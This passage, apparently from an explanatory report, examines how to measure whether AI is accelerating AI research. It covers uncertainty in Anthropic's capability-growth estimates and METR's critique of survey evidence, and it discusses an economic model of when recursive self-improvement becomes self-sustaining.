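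The measured rate is uncertain too. Anthropic's estimate of how much ECI growth had sped up by Mythos Preview depended on where it assumed the old trend had ended. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (a factor of 1.9) if the break was at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (a factor of 4.3) if it was at Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview came only two months after Opus 4.6, so the larger figure rests mostly on one jump between two models. Requiring the acceleration to be "sustained" guards against reading too much into such a jump.

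Where other evidence is missing, companies often ask employees how much faster AI makes them. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR points out that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are difficult to get. It also thinks Anthropic overlooks that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it, so evidence that people remain involved is only partly reassuring.

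A company could estimate progress without AI more directly by randomly giving some teams the newest model and others an older one, then comparing their results a few months later. This would still miss some effects, because teams share discoveries and compete for computing power. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking several measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labor.

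### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI can speed up research without starting a process that keeps accelerating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps getting faster without any growth in outside inputs, such as researchers and training compute. In the paper's model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps find even better algorithms.

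The strength of this loop depends on elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ the rate at which it improves, and C the capability of AI. The loop sustains itself if

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1.

The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, and it is small if ideas are getting harder to find. The product is the effect through AI, or how much improved algorithms raise capability times how much that capability speeds up new discoveries. If the sum is below 1, growth slows unless people keep adding researchers or computing power. This could happen even if AI did all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues don't treat full automation as sufficient.

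Using existing data, they estimate that for the loop to sustain itself, each additional ECI point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%, which would double it about every five points. Their rough estimate of the actual effect since coding agents arrived is 9%, which doubles productivity about every eight points. They conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining but has been getting stronger, and they don't rule out that it could become self-sustaining in the near future.

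The conclusion depends heavily on numbers that outsiders can only estimate. The 9% comes from reported gains in engineers' productivity, which may be too high for the reasons METR gives. The 15% threshold depends on the return to research, or how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency at about 6.5 when they measure capability with the ECI, so the threshold is

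required gain per point = 1/(6.5 × return to research).

A return of 1 gives a threshold of 15%. That return is about right if research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year. The published estimates the paper lists for algorithmic efficiency include growth of three times a year and ten times a year. If efficiency grew tenfold while research effort still tripled, the return would be ln 10/ln 3, or 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so the loop would already be self-sustaining at 9%. A lower estimate of algorithmic progress would raise the threshold.

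Companies could narrow this range without revealing their methods. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They also suggest a cheap survey of research managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would help show whether a company would still have to wait for experiments to finish if AI did most of its research.
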